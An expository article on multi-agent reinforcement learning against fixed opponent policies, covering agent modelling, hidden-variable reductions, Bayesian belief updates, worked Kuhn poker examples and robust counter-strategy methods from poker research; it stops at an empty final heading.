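# Learning to adapt to fixed opponent policies by explicit agent modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning

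## Learning to respond to players whose policies do not change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same surroundings, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

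Sometimes only one of the agents is learning. The other players' policies stay fixed while the learner trains and plays, but the learner does not know which policies they are. For example, it may not know whether a new teammate will wait for help or go off alone, or how often a rival bluffs. A common approach is to train a second component alongside the learner's own policy. This component infers how the other players behave from the interaction so far, and the policy acts on that inference. Researchers call this agent modelling. Many also call it opponent modelling, even when the other players are teammates. Albrecht and Stone, in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018), trace that term to early work on competitive games such as chess. The learning agent is called the controlled agent (some papers write "ego agent"), and every other player is called a modelled agent.

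### The game and the objective

The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable stochastic game. At each step, the players may see only part of the world's state, and they all choose their actions at the same time. Their actions, together with chance, determine the next state, what each player observes and how much reward each receives. The players' rewards may be identical (as in a team), directly opposed (as in two-player poker) or somewhere in between.

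*Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) defines a partially observable stochastic game as a tuple $\langle I, S, b_0, \{A_i\}, \{O_i\}, P, \{R_i\}\rangle$, where $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ is the set of states and $b_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states. Agent $i$ has a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of observations $O_i$. $P(s', \vec{o} \mid s, \vec{a})$ is the probability that the joint action $\vec{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and joint observation $\vec{o}$, and $R_i(s, \vec{a})$ is agent $i$'s reward. With only one agent, the game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If that agent also sees the whole state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

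An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one complete play of the game. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 usually shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. A best response to the other players' policies is a policy that earns the highest expected return against them. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, and $U_i$ for agent $i$'s expected return. A policy $\pi^{*}$ is then a best response if

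$$U_i(\pi^{*}, \pi_{-i}) = \max_{\pi}\, U_i(\pi, \pi_{-i}).$$

Several policies may tie, and *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) accordingly defines the best response as a set.

A learner that knew $\pi_{-i}$ could compute a best response and stop there. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem for a learner that does not. They number the controlled agent 1 and treat all other players together as one agent, written $-1$. The modelled agent's policy comes from a policy set $\Pi = \{\pi^{-1,1}, \dots, \pi^{-1,K}\}$ of $K$ fixed policies, which the experimenters write by hand or train beforehand. Their own experiments use ten for each game. At the start of an episode a random draw picks one of the $K$, each with probability $1/K$, and that policy stays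 in force until the episode ends. The controlled agent's policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, should make this average as large as possible:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\theta), \qquad J_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_k\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H\right].$$

Here $J_k(\theta)$ is the expected return of $\pi_\theta$ against policy $k$, $H$ is the length of the episode, and $r_1, \dots, r_H$ are the rewards the controlled agent receives after each of its actions, in order. The controlled agent never sees the index $k$ during training or play.

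The formula measures average performance against the $K$ fixed policies, so a policy can score well and still lose badly to one of them. It also doesn't cover players from outside the set. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the problem with two sets of fixed policies, one for training and one for testing, which may overlap. Policies that appear only in the test set are called unseen policies.

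### From a game to one hidden variable

Suppose that the policy set holds a single policy and that everyone sees the whole state. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, show that the game then collapses into an ordinary MDP. From the controlled agent's side, the chance of moving from state $S$ to state $S'$ after its own action $a_i$ is

$$T_{\pi_{-i}}(S' \mid S, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(S' \mid S, a_i, a_{-i})\,\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid S),$$

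an average over what the other player might do. The rewards average in the same way. Since $\pi_{-i}$ never changes, these averages never change either, and the other player has become part of the surroundings, no different in kind from a slippery floor. The same reasoning works when players see only part of the state. Fixing the other players' policies then leaves a POMDP, as *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) sets out, and its solution is the best response.

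A fixed policy can still respond to what other players do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so its actions can change while its rule stays the same. Zhu and Lin prove that if the other player's policy depends only on the last five steps, the controlled agent has a best response that also depends on no more than the last five steps.

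When the set holds several policies, the controlled agent faces one of several MDPs and cannot tell at the outset which. Zhu and Lin handle this by enlarging the state to include the other player's policy as well as the state of the world. The agent observes the state of the world but not the policy, which stays the same for the whole episode. This makes the game a single-agent problem with one hidden variable. Bernstein and colleagues had already added the other players' plans to each agent's state in an algorithm for solving games exactly. In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) study the same structure without other players. In their latent MDP, a random draw picks one of $M$ MDPs at the start of each episode, and the agent must act without knowing which.

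What happens during the episode carries information about the hidden variable. The controlled agent can summarise that information as a belief, a probability for each policy in the set, and Bayes' rule updates the belief after every step. Write $b_t(k)$ for the probability of policy $k$ before the step, and $\ell_t(k)$ for the probability of the agent's latest observation if policy $k$ is the one in use. Then

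$$b_{t+1}(k) = \frac{b_t(k)\,\ell_t(k)}{\sum_j b_t(j)\,\ell_t(j)}.$$

In Kwon and colleagues' version, $\ell_t(k)$ is the probability of the next state multiplied by the probability of the reward. If the state is also partly hidden, the belief must cover combinations of state and policy, and the sums soon become too large to compute. Systems such as MeLIBA train a neural network to approximate the update.

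A policy without memory can use none of this, so in each state it has to settle on one way of acting that does tolerably against all $K$ players. A policy with memory can start from that compromise and move towards the best response to the player it faces. Memory never lowers the best attainable return, because a memoryless policy is a special case of a history-dependent one, as the definitions in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) show. How much memory raises the return depends on the set of players. Kwon and colleagues, whose rewards are all 0 or 1, note that the best memoryless policy earns at least $1/M$ of what the best history-dependent policy earns, because a learner can always play the policy that is optimal in the MDP offering the most reward, and this will be the right choice one time in $M$. In some games the memoryless learner barely exceeds this minimum. If ten partners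 each always play a different one of ten actions and only a match is rewarded, a memoryless learner matches one time in ten, while a learner that sees and remembers the partner's first action matches from the second round on.

Finding the best adaptive policy exactly is PSPACE-hard even when every MDP is known in advance, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that just storing the solution can take exponentially large space. If the agent also has to learn the MDPs, Kwon and colleagues show that some cases require on the order of $(SA)^M$ episodes for even an approximate solution, with $M$ MDPs, $S$ states and $A$ actions. These are worst-case results. They also show that a polynomial number of episodes is enough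 when the MDPs differ clearly enough and the agent starts from a good initial estimate. Practical systems train a network to adapt as well as it can, without solving the problem exactly.

### A partner with one of two habits

A small game shows how much an agent can gain by adapting to its partner. In every round, the agent and its partner each choose A or B, and the agent earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. The partner is one of two types, chosen by a coin toss before the first round. An A-type plays A with probability 0.8 in every round, and a B-type plays B with probability 0.8.

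Without memory the controlled agent earns 0.5 a round whatever it does. If it always plays A, it matches an A-type 80% of the time and a B-type 20% of the time, and the average is one half. If it knew the type it would earn 0.8. An adaptive learner ends up in between. Suppose the partner opens with A. Bayes' rule lifts the probability of an A-type from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8,$$

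and playing A in the next round then earns $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ on average. A second A takes the belief to about 0.94 and the expected reward to about 0.76.

| Partner's actions so far | Probability of an A-type | Best choice | Expected reward next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | either | 0.50 |
| A | 0.80 | A | 0.68 |
| A, A | 0.94 | A | 0.76 |
| A, B | 0.50 | either | 0.50 |
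| A, A, A | 0.98 | A | 0.79 |

Each A multiplies the odds that the opponent is an A-type by four and each B divides them by four, so the learner only has to remember how many more As than Bs it has seen. Over ten rounds, a learner that plays whichever action it has seen more often collects about 7.2 on average, compared with 5 for a learner without memory and 8 for one that knows the type. In the first round it collects 0.3 less on average than the learner that knows the type, because it has no observations to use.

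The learner can infer the partner's action exactly from its own action and reward, without observing it. If the learner played A, a reward of 1 means the partner also played A, and a reward of 0 means the partner played B. If the learner can see neither the partner's action nor its own reward, both partner types produce the same experience, so $\ell_t(k)$ is equal for the two and the belief stays at 0.5 throughout the game. The expected reward also stays at 0.5, and no model can improve on it.

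During play, LIAM, a system by Papoudakis and colleagues, relies only on what the controlled agent itself observes and does. They note that, in general, the modelled agent's actions must therefore affect the controlled agent's observations. Otherwise the model learns no more than an average over the possible behaviours. LIAM does not take the reward as an input, so in the matching game the controlled agent would have to observe the partner's choice in some other way.

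In this game, the learner gives up no reward to get information, because either action reveals what the partner did. That changes if the learner can also sit out for a sure 0.55, which reveals nothing. A learner that looks one round ahead always sits out, since 0.55 beats the 0.5 it expects from guessing, and it never finds out who its partner is. Even with only two rounds to play, it would do better to guess in the first. It would then expect 0.5 in the first round and 0.68 in the second, a total of 1.18, against 1.10 for sitting out twice. The objective sums reward over the whole episode, so a policy that maximises it will give up immediate reward for information when that information is expected to raise later reward by more. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that calculate this value of information by looking ahead, but the computation they need grows exponentially.

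The matching game is a simple form of latent bandit. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) gives the example of a website that can recommend only a few items before a visitor of unknown type leaves. There too, the aim is to find the best policy that uses the history of the episode.

Zhu and Lin prove that in a repeated game, which has only one state, a learner earns exactly as much against an opponent drawn from a set of memoryless policies as against a single player who mixes those policies afresh in every round. The proof assumes that the learner's action probabilities do not depend on the past, so it covers only learners without memory. In the matching game, the single player would toss a fair coin each round, and nobody can earn more than 0.5 a round against a fair coin. A memoryless learner can therefore earn at most 0.5 a round in the example, but the proof does not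 rule out the adaptive learner's 0.68 and 0.76.

### Explicit and implicit models

An agent can keep what it has inferred about its partner in an explicit or an implicit model. An explicit model is a separate component that learns to predict something about the modelled agent, such as its next action, its goal or which policy of the set it is using. An implicit model is held in the policy's own memory, typically a recurrent neural network that carries a list of numbers from step to step. The policy trains on reward alone, and it learns to remember the partner's habits if doing so increases reward. Papoudakis and colleagues use a recurrent policy as the baseline for their method. They also observe that each fixed policy amounts to a separate task for the learner, which makes general methods for adapting to new tasks direct alternatives to agent modelling.

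Albrecht and Stone use "implicit" somewhat more widely, to include choosing from a library of ready-made strategies, each suited to a particular opponent, instead of making a prediction. They say implicit modelling merges prediction and planning, which may help each other, whereas an explicit model is separate from the planner, so people can inspect it and use it with a different planner.

If an explicit model reads only local information, a large enough and well enough trained memory could extract everything the model gives the policy from the same history. In the matching game, both need only the number of As minus the number of Bs. Any advantage of the explicit model must therefore come from training. Rewards may be rare and depend on much besides the partner, whereas a prediction about the partner can have a correct answer at every step. Predictions therefore provide a richer training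 signal, but it helps only to the extent that the partner's behaviour affects the return. Experiments are needed to determine how often training on these predictions is worthwhile.

During training, the experimenters usually run all the players, so they can record the modelled agent's observations and actions, or even the index $k$, and use this privileged information as the target for the model's predictions. During play, the controlled agent may meet another company's robot or a player at the far end of a building, and it has only its local information. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that earlier methods commonly assumed access to the modelled agent's observations and actions during play as well. LIAM needs them only in training, as does MIX, the system of Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues.

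Theory gives some reason to expect that privileged information helps. Kwon and colleagues show that an agent that can identify the hidden MDP after each episode can quickly learn to perform as well as a planner given the true parameters. The agent still has to act without knowing which MDP it is in, but the label it gets afterwards means it doesn't have to work out the possible MDPs from unlabelled episodes, which is much harder.

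### Where this fits within opponent modelling

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent. Their survey groups modelling methods by what they predict and how, and five of its categories matter most for learning against fixed policies.

Policy reconstruction models the other player's decision rule from its past actions. The oldest example is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Later methods keep separate counts for different situations, or fit a decision tree, a finite automaton or a neural network. Such a model can represent almost any behaviour, but it may need many observations before it is useful.

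Type-based reasoning starts from a list of known policies and updates a belief over them, as in the matching game. When the true policy or a close relative is on the list, a few observations are often enough. In the matching game the list gives no advantage, since an agent that counts As and Bs makes the same choices. The list helps in games with many situations, where one action in one situation shifts the predictions for all the others. The risk is that the list omits the true policy. If the partner strictly alternates between A and B, starting with A, the type-based learner guesses in every odd round and plays A in every even round, when the partner plays B. It therefore earns 0.25 a round, half of what it would earn by always playing A. As Albrecht and Stone stress, the learner's beliefs measure only how likely the types are relative to one another, so they cannot reveal that all the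 types are wrong.

Classification labels the player, for example as "aggressive" or "defensive", and the controlled agent can then use a strategy prepared for that label. The classifier usually learns from recorded games before the interaction begins. The survey describes one that was trained on expert replays to sort StarCraft players into six strategies. Such models are often hard to update during play.

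Plan recognition infers the other player's goal and the steps it intends to take to reach it. The goal is more useful than the next action for predicting what the player will do much later. But most of the methods in the survey assume an observer who only watches, while a controlled agent has to act at the same time and may change what the other player does.

In recursive reasoning, the agent simulates the other player's thinking, including that player's thinking about the agent, down to a chosen depth. One study of human play estimated an average depth of 1.5 levels. The method requires a lot of computation and assumes that the other player is rational. It is least useful against fixed policies that do not model the controlled agent, because they contain no nested reasoning to simulate.

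Deep reinforcement learning systems for fixed policies borrow from several of these traditions. The policy set is equivalent to the list of types. A network that predicts the next action does policy reconstruction, one that identifies the policy in use does classification, and one that predicts where a player is heading does a simple form of plan recognition. Unlike the earlier methods, these systems do most of the work during training, over many episodes against the whole set, so in play the network only has to turn the latest observations into a prediction.

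### Players that learn

All of this assumes that the other players' policies stay fixed. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe the problems that arise when the other players also learn. The controlled agent's expected return can change even when its own policy does not, because another player has updated. The averages in $T_{\pi_{-i}}$ are no longer constant, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods no longer hold. A model of another player also becomes less accurate, since its data come from policies that player no longer uses. If all the players model one another, each also has to consider what the others expect of it. According to Albrecht and Stone, early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid tracking such changes, and their survey lists changing behaviour among the open problems.

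Whether a player counts as fixed or learning depends partly on the time scale. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* allows the other players' policies to be any mapping from their histories to action probabilities, including learning algorithms. A partner that learns by a set rule during an episode and resets before the next formally has a fixed policy with a long memory, and the reduction to a hidden variable still holds. The reduction fails when the partner carries what it has learned from one episode into the next.

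Opponent shaping, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes it, assumes that the other players are learning and tries to influence how they learn. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes two families of methods. Methods such as LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) build the other player's update rule into the agent's own update. Methods such as M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) use an outer agent that learns, over many of the other player's updates, how to direct an inner agent that plays the game. Suppose that the partner in the matching game also earned 1 for a match and gradually shifted towards whichever action had earned a reward. A shaping agent would play A steadily, the partner would learn to play A too, and they would soon match in nearly every round. Against the fixed partner, the learner cannot do better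 than 0.8, because nothing it does changes the partner's habits.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues make a corresponding distinction in the literature. In single-episode modelling, the controlled agent meets a fresh draw of policies in each episode and has to adapt before the episode ends. In cross-episode modelling, which includes opponent shaping, it meets the same players repeatedly while they change. Neither category covers repeated play against an opponent who does not change, which matters in poker because a program may play many hands against one such opponent. Papoudakis and colleagues count each hand as an episode and say the main difference between the poker work and their own is that their agent has only one episode in which to adapt. More time with the same player makes the problem a good deal easier. In the ten-round matching game, a learner that gets a new partner in every episode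 falls about 0.8 short of the informed player each time. If it keeps the same partner for a hundred episodes and remembers what it has learned, its total shortfall over all of them is little more than 0.8.

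## Poker programs and the library of counter-strategies

A poker program that plays hundreds of hands against one unchanging opponent has time to learn its habits, but it sees the opponent's cards only at a showdown, when both players have stayed in to the end. Luck can also outweigh skill over a short match. The program can avoid these difficulties by ignoring the opponent's habits and playing its part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies (the poker researchers' word for policies) that are best responses to each other. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. But because it is designed for a perfect opponent, it may win little against a weak one.

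### Kuhn poker worked through

Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) used it in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* to measure how fast a program can learn a fixed opponent's weaknesses. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues still use it as one of their test games for MIX. The deck has three cards: Jack, Queen and King. Each player antes 1 chip and gets one card. The learner, who acts first here, either bets 1 chip or passes. If the learner bets, the opponent either calls by matching the bet or folds. If the learner passes, the opponent can pass or bet. A second pass leads to a showdown, while a bet means the learner must call or fold. At a showdown, the higher card wins the pot.

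Hoehn and colleagues remove moves that are never better than their alternatives, such as folding a King or calling with a Jack. Two probabilities then fully describe the opponent, which bluffs with a Jack after a pass with probability $\eta$ and calls a bet with a Queen with probability $\xi$. The learner chooses only how often to bluff with a Jack ($\alpha$), call with a Queen ($\beta$) and bet with a King ($\gamma$).

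If the learner passes with a Jack, it loses its ante whatever the opponent holds. If it bluffs against a King, it loses one more chip than by passing. Against a Queen, the bluff wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls, which happens with probability $\xi$. The average is $1 - 3\xi$, which is $2 - 3\xi$ better than passing. The opponent is equally likely to hold either card, so bluffing is better on average when $2 - 3\xi > 1$, or $\xi < 1/3$.

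With a Queen, the learner passes and may then face a bet. Calling instead of folding turns a loss of 1 into a win of 2 if the opponent is bluffing with a Jack, and into a loss of 2 if it has the King. A King always bets and a Jack bets with probability $\eta$, so calling pays if $3\eta$ is more than 1. With a King, a bet wins an extra chip from a Queen that calls, while a pass wins an extra chip from a Jack that bluffs. The learner should therefore bet if $\xi$ is greater than $\eta$. Averaging over the six possible deals gives the learner's expected winnings per hand:

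$$V = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[\alpha(1-3\xi) + \beta(3\eta-1) + \gamma(\xi-\eta) - \eta\right].$$

The lines $\xi = 1/3$, $\eta = 1/3$ and $\xi = \eta$ cross at one point and cut the opponent's possible strategies into six regions, each with its own best response.

| Opponent's habits | Bluff with a Jack? | Call with a Queen? | Bet with a King? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta < \xi < 1/3$ | yes | no | yes |
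| $\xi < \eta < 1/3$ | yes | no | no |
| $\xi < 1/3 < \eta$ | yes | yes | no |
| $1/3 < \xi < \eta$ | no | yes | no |
| $1/3 < \eta < \xi$ | no | yes | yes |
| $\eta < 1/3 < \xi$ | no | no | yes |

The crossing point, $\eta = \xi = 1/3$, is the opponent's equilibrium strategy. There the three brackets are zero, and the learner loses 1/18 of a chip per hand whatever it does. The learner has many equilibrium strategies, one for each $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, with $\alpha = \gamma/3$ and $\beta = (1+\gamma)/3$. Substituting these values into the formula gives $-1/18$ for every $\eta$ and $\xi$, so an equilibrium learner cannot do worse than that, but it also gains nothing from these mistakes.

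Suppose the opponent bluffs too much and calls too little, with $\eta = 0.6$ and $\xi = 0.1$. The learner should bluff with its Jacks, call with its Queens and pass with its Kings to invite a bluff. It then earns $(0.7 + 0.8 - 0.6)/6 = 0.15$ a hand. Over 200 hands it would win 30 chips, whereas equilibrium play would lose about 11.

### Learning a strategy from partly hidden hands

The learner has to estimate $\eta$ and $\xi$ to find the right row of the table. Hoehn and colleagues let it explore for a set number of hands, then switch to the best response to its estimate and stop learning. It needed about 200 hands of exploration to come close to the maximum of roughly 0.04 a hand against a typical opponent ($\eta = 0.17$, $\xi = 0.2$), and several hundred against most of the others. They conclude that a program is unlikely to exploit an opponent fully in a short match, even in this tiny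 game. It can still do better than equilibrium play, and switching after about 50 hands worked well for matches of between 100 and 400 hands.

How the learner explores also makes a difference. All its equilibrium strategies lose 1/18 a hand, but with $\gamma = 0$ it never opens with a bet, so it gets no data on how often the opponent calls. Hoehn and colleagues found that equilibrium strategies with $\gamma$ above 0.7 led to better results after the switch, without losing more during exploration.

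Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, set out a Bayesian method for larger games. Their program starts with a prior, a probability distribution over whole strategies $\sigma$ that the opponent might be using, and updates it after each hand:

$$P(\sigma \mid \text{hands}) \propto P(\sigma) \prod_{h \,\in\, \text{showdowns}} P(h \mid \sigma) \prod_{h \,\in\, \text{folds}} \sum_{c} P(h, c \mid \sigma).$$

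A showdown reveals the opponent's cards, so the program multiplies the probabilities that $\sigma$ assigns to the opponent's actions with those cards. After a fold, it sums this product over every set of cards $c$ that the opponent could have held. In Kuhn poker, if the learner bets with a Jack and the opponent folds, the opponent must have had the Queen, so the fold is as informative as a showdown. If the learner bets with a King, a fold could come from a Jack, which always folds, or from a Queen, which folds with probability $1-\xi$. The likelihood is then proportional to $1 + (1-\xi)$, so the fold is only weak evidence that the opponent calls too rarely.

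The program can act on its belief about the opponent in several ways. The Bayesian best response maximises expected winnings over the whole belief. Playing the best response to the single most probable strategy takes less computation. Thompson sampling draws one strategy at random, according to its probability, and plays the best response to that, so the program keeps trying out less likely explanations.

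Responding only to the most probable strategy can work poorly. A Kuhn learner might give a 60% chance to the opponent above and a 40% chance to one that never bluffs and always calls. The best response to the likelier opponent earns 0.15 against it but loses 0.5 against the other, for an average loss of 0.11. The Bayesian best response is to call with Queens, bet with Kings and never bluff, which loses only 0.03 on average. This is not the best response to either opponent alone, so a program that picks one opponent and looks up the best response to it would never find this strategy.

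Southey and colleagues tested the three responses in Leduc hold'em, a six-card game they devised with two rounds of betting. At the start of each 200-hand match, the program drew 1,000 strategies from the prior and treated them as the only candidates. Against opponents also drawn from the prior, all three responses did better than Vexbot, then a leading opponent-modelling program, which relied on observed frequencies. The three earned about the same, because one of the 1,000 candidates usually had most of the probability in fewer than 20 hands. The researchers acknowledge that opponents drawn from the program's own prior are the easiest case for it.

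Vexbot could also wrongly predict that the opponent would always show a winning hand, and it then folded so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected the prediction. Texas hold'em has about $10^{18}$ states, so a program almost never meets the same situation twice. Southey and colleagues therefore gave their Bayesian program an expert's prior with ten parameters, such as how often the opponent bluffs or sets traps. Over 200 hands it earned nearly the same amount as Vexbot, though it did slightly better late in the match.

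### When the model is wrong

A best response to one strategy can lose heavily to others. The reply that earns 0.15 in the Kuhn example earns $(2\eta - 3\xi)/6$ against an opponent that bluffs with probability $\eta$ and calls with a Queen with probability $\xi$. If the opponent still bluffs 60% of the time but calls with 40% of its Queens instead of 10%, the profit falls to zero. Against an opponent that never bluffs and always calls, the learner loses 0.5 a hand, nine times its loss at equilibrium. An opponent could also deliberately bluff too often for a while to lure the learner into this reply.

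The restricted Nash response, from Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, is a compromise between trusting the model and ignoring it. The program solves an altered game in which the opponent has to follow the model $\hat{\sigma}$ with probability $p$ and can otherwise play as it likes. The learner cannot see which of the two applies. Its strategy $\pi$ therefore maximises

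$$p\,V(\pi, \hat{\sigma}) + (1-p)\,\min_{\sigma} V(\pi, \sigma).$$

With $p = 0$ this gives equilibrium play, and with $p = 1$ an ordinary best response. For the Kuhn opponent with $\eta = 0.6$ and $\xi = 0.1$, the solution changes at two values of $p$:

| Trust in the model, $p$ | Learner's strategy | Winnings if the model is right | Winnings in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.56 | equilibrium | −0.056 | −0.056 |
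| 0.56 to 0.74 | call with Queens, never open with a bet | +0.033 | −0.167 |
| above 0.74 | also bluff with every Jack | +0.150 | −0.500 |

Calling with every Queen exploits the opponent at fairly low risk. It gains 0.089 a hand if the model is right and loses 0.111 in the worst case. Also bluffing with every Jack gains another 0.117 but loses a further 0.333 in the worst case, so it makes sense only when the learner is quite sure of its model. In two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that their restricted responses were much more robust than best responses but still exploited an opponent's suspected tendency.

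Using a single $p$ assumes that the model is equally reliable everywhere. But a program may have seen an opponent's first bets thousands of times and the opponent's response to a rare sequence of raises only once. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, by Johanson and Bowling, therefore gives each situation its own $p$, which rises with the number of observations. Where data are scarce, the opponent in the altered game is mostly free to depart from the model.

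In safe exploitation, the designer instead decides how much the program may lose if the model is wrong. McCracken and Bowling's $\varepsilon$-safe response is the strategy that wins the most against the model among those whose worst-case result is at most $\varepsilon$ below the equilibrium value. Every restricted Nash response is $\varepsilon$-safe for some $\varepsilon$, which is 0.111 for the middle row of the table. Ganzfried and Sandholm later worked out how far a program can safely deviate from equilibrium during repeated play. They demonstrated their algorithms in Kuhn poker, but the algorithms require calculations during play that are too slow in a large game, such as how much an opponent could win against a given strategy.

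### A portfolio prepared in advance

In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (2013), Bard, Johanson and colleagues avoid slow calculations during play by preparing a small portfolio of robust responses beforehand. During the match, the program estimates only how much each response would earn against the current opponent. They call this implicit modelling because the program represents the opponent only through these estimates. In deep reinforcement learning, by contrast, the term usually refers to a network's memory.

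Hoehn and colleagues had tried a similar method in Kuhn poker, choosing among the six best responses and one equilibrium strategy. It learned more slowly than direct estimation of $\eta$ and $\xi$ and still had not converged after 900 hands. This is less surprising given that Kuhn poker has only two numbers to estimate but seven strategies to compare. Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has more than $10^{14}$ information sets, which are situations as one player sees them. An unrestricted explicit model needs action probabilities for each of them, while a portfolio of four strategies needs only four numbers, however large the game is.

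Bard and colleagues built their portfolio from the logs of 13 programs in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each program. They computed a data-biased response to each program and tuned it to limit its worst-case losses. The same computation produced a mimic, a strategy that imitates the program in the logs. They then chose four of the responses for the portfolio, adding one at a time. At each step, they added the response that most increased the winnings of a player who knew which response in the portfolio to use against each mimic.

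During play, the program chooses among the responses using a bandit algorithm, a method for repeatedly picking from several options with unknown payoffs. This one, a version of Exp4, gives more weight to responses with higher estimated winnings but gives each at least 2%. The program plays a weighted mixture of all four, so it can use every hand to update all four estimates, correcting for how likely each response was to take the actions the program took. It also calculates what it would have won with other private cards, given the same actions by the opponent, which removes much of the luck from the estimates. Exp4's guarantees do not require a fixed opponent, unlike those of UCB, the simpler bandit algorithm that earlier poker programs used.

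The researchers measured winnings over matches of 3,000 hands, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Against all 13 mimics, the four-response portfolio won 293 per hand and an equilibrium strategy won 174. A single robust response to the pooled data behind the four responses won 275 without adapting to its opponent. About 85% of the portfolio's improvement over equilibrium therefore came from knowing how such programs tend to play, and the rest came from identifying which one it was playing.

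A harder test used the entrants of the 2011 competition, for which the program had no tailored responses. Its makers' original entry had come third with 224. When they replaced it with the four-response program and replayed its matches, the program won 317 and the runner-up 277. A larger portfolio also came first, with 290, but its lead was within the margin of error. A larger portfolio is more likely to contain a good response, but the program also spends more hands trying poor ones.

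### Opponents outside the library

A belief over a list of strategies assumes that the opponent uses one of them throughout. Suppose the partner in the matching game tossed a coin before every round to choose between being an A-type and a B-type. After 100 rounds, the numbers of As and Bs would typically differ by about eight, and a learner that assumes one fixed type would put the odds at $4^8$, or about 65,000 to 1, in favour of the type that is ahead. The error does not reduce the learner's reward in that game, because every choice earns 0.5, but in poker it can lead the program to choose a poor counter-strategy.

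Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, estimate the proportions of a mixture instead. Their method SLME assumes that the opponent picks a strategy from the library afresh before each hand, with fixed probabilities $\pi_m$. It starts with equal probabilities and repeats two steps. For every recorded hand, it computes how likely each library strategy is to have produced it, given the current $\pi$. It then sets each $\pi_m$ to the average of these likelihoods over all hands. If $q_t^m$ is the probability of hand $t$ under strategy $m$, one round of the calculation is

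$$\pi_m \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_m\, q_t^m}{\sum_r \pi_r\, q_t^r}.$$

A second method, OISR, estimates the opponent's action probabilities directly instead of using a library. It does this only for situations that might have occurred in the recorded hands, given what the learner saw, and uses a default everywhere else. This takes much less computation than FMAP, the method in Ganzfried's *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), which fits the entire strategy at once. Both methods approach a correct model as hands accumulate, provided the learner explores enough. The model may still differ from the opponent's true strategy in ways that never show up in the learner's observations, but these don't affect the learner's winnings.

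Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods in Leduc poker, where each player has 468 information sets, and in a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal. The opponents were single library strategies, mixtures of library strategies, or strategies that no mixture could reproduce. They measured regret, the winnings the learner loses by responding to its model instead of the real opponent. They scaled it so that 0 means a perfect response and 1 means a response no better than assuming the opponent acts at random.

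When the opponent played a single strategy from the library, the Bayesian method brought regret below 0.07 after only five hands of Leduc. Against mixtures, its regret stayed between 0.07 and 0.15 no matter how many hands it observed, while SLME's regret was below 0.07 after 47 hands and below 0.01 after 468. OISR and FMAP needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as many observations as SLME to get below 0.07.

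Against opponents outside the library, the ranking reversed. Both library methods did about as well as the random-play assumption or worse, and more data did not help. OISR reached a regret of 0.058 in Leduc, but only after 46,800 hands. In a separate test where the learner updated its model after each of 4,680 hands, OISR's regret averaged 0.49 and FMAP's 0.54, while the library methods and an older estimation method scored between 1.6 and 3.9. A program relying on the wrong library would therefore have done better to assume random play. However, these opponents suit that assumption unusually well, because the researchers drew their action probabilities at random, with random play as the average. A human player or a competition program would probably have more in common with a well-chosen library.

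In the same test, exploration raised OISR's average regret from 0.49 to 1.4. OISR took random actions 10% of the time, which is enough to guarantee that it eventually learns a correct model, but 4,680 hands were too few for the extra information to make up for the losses those actions caused.

### Teaching a network when to leave equilibrium

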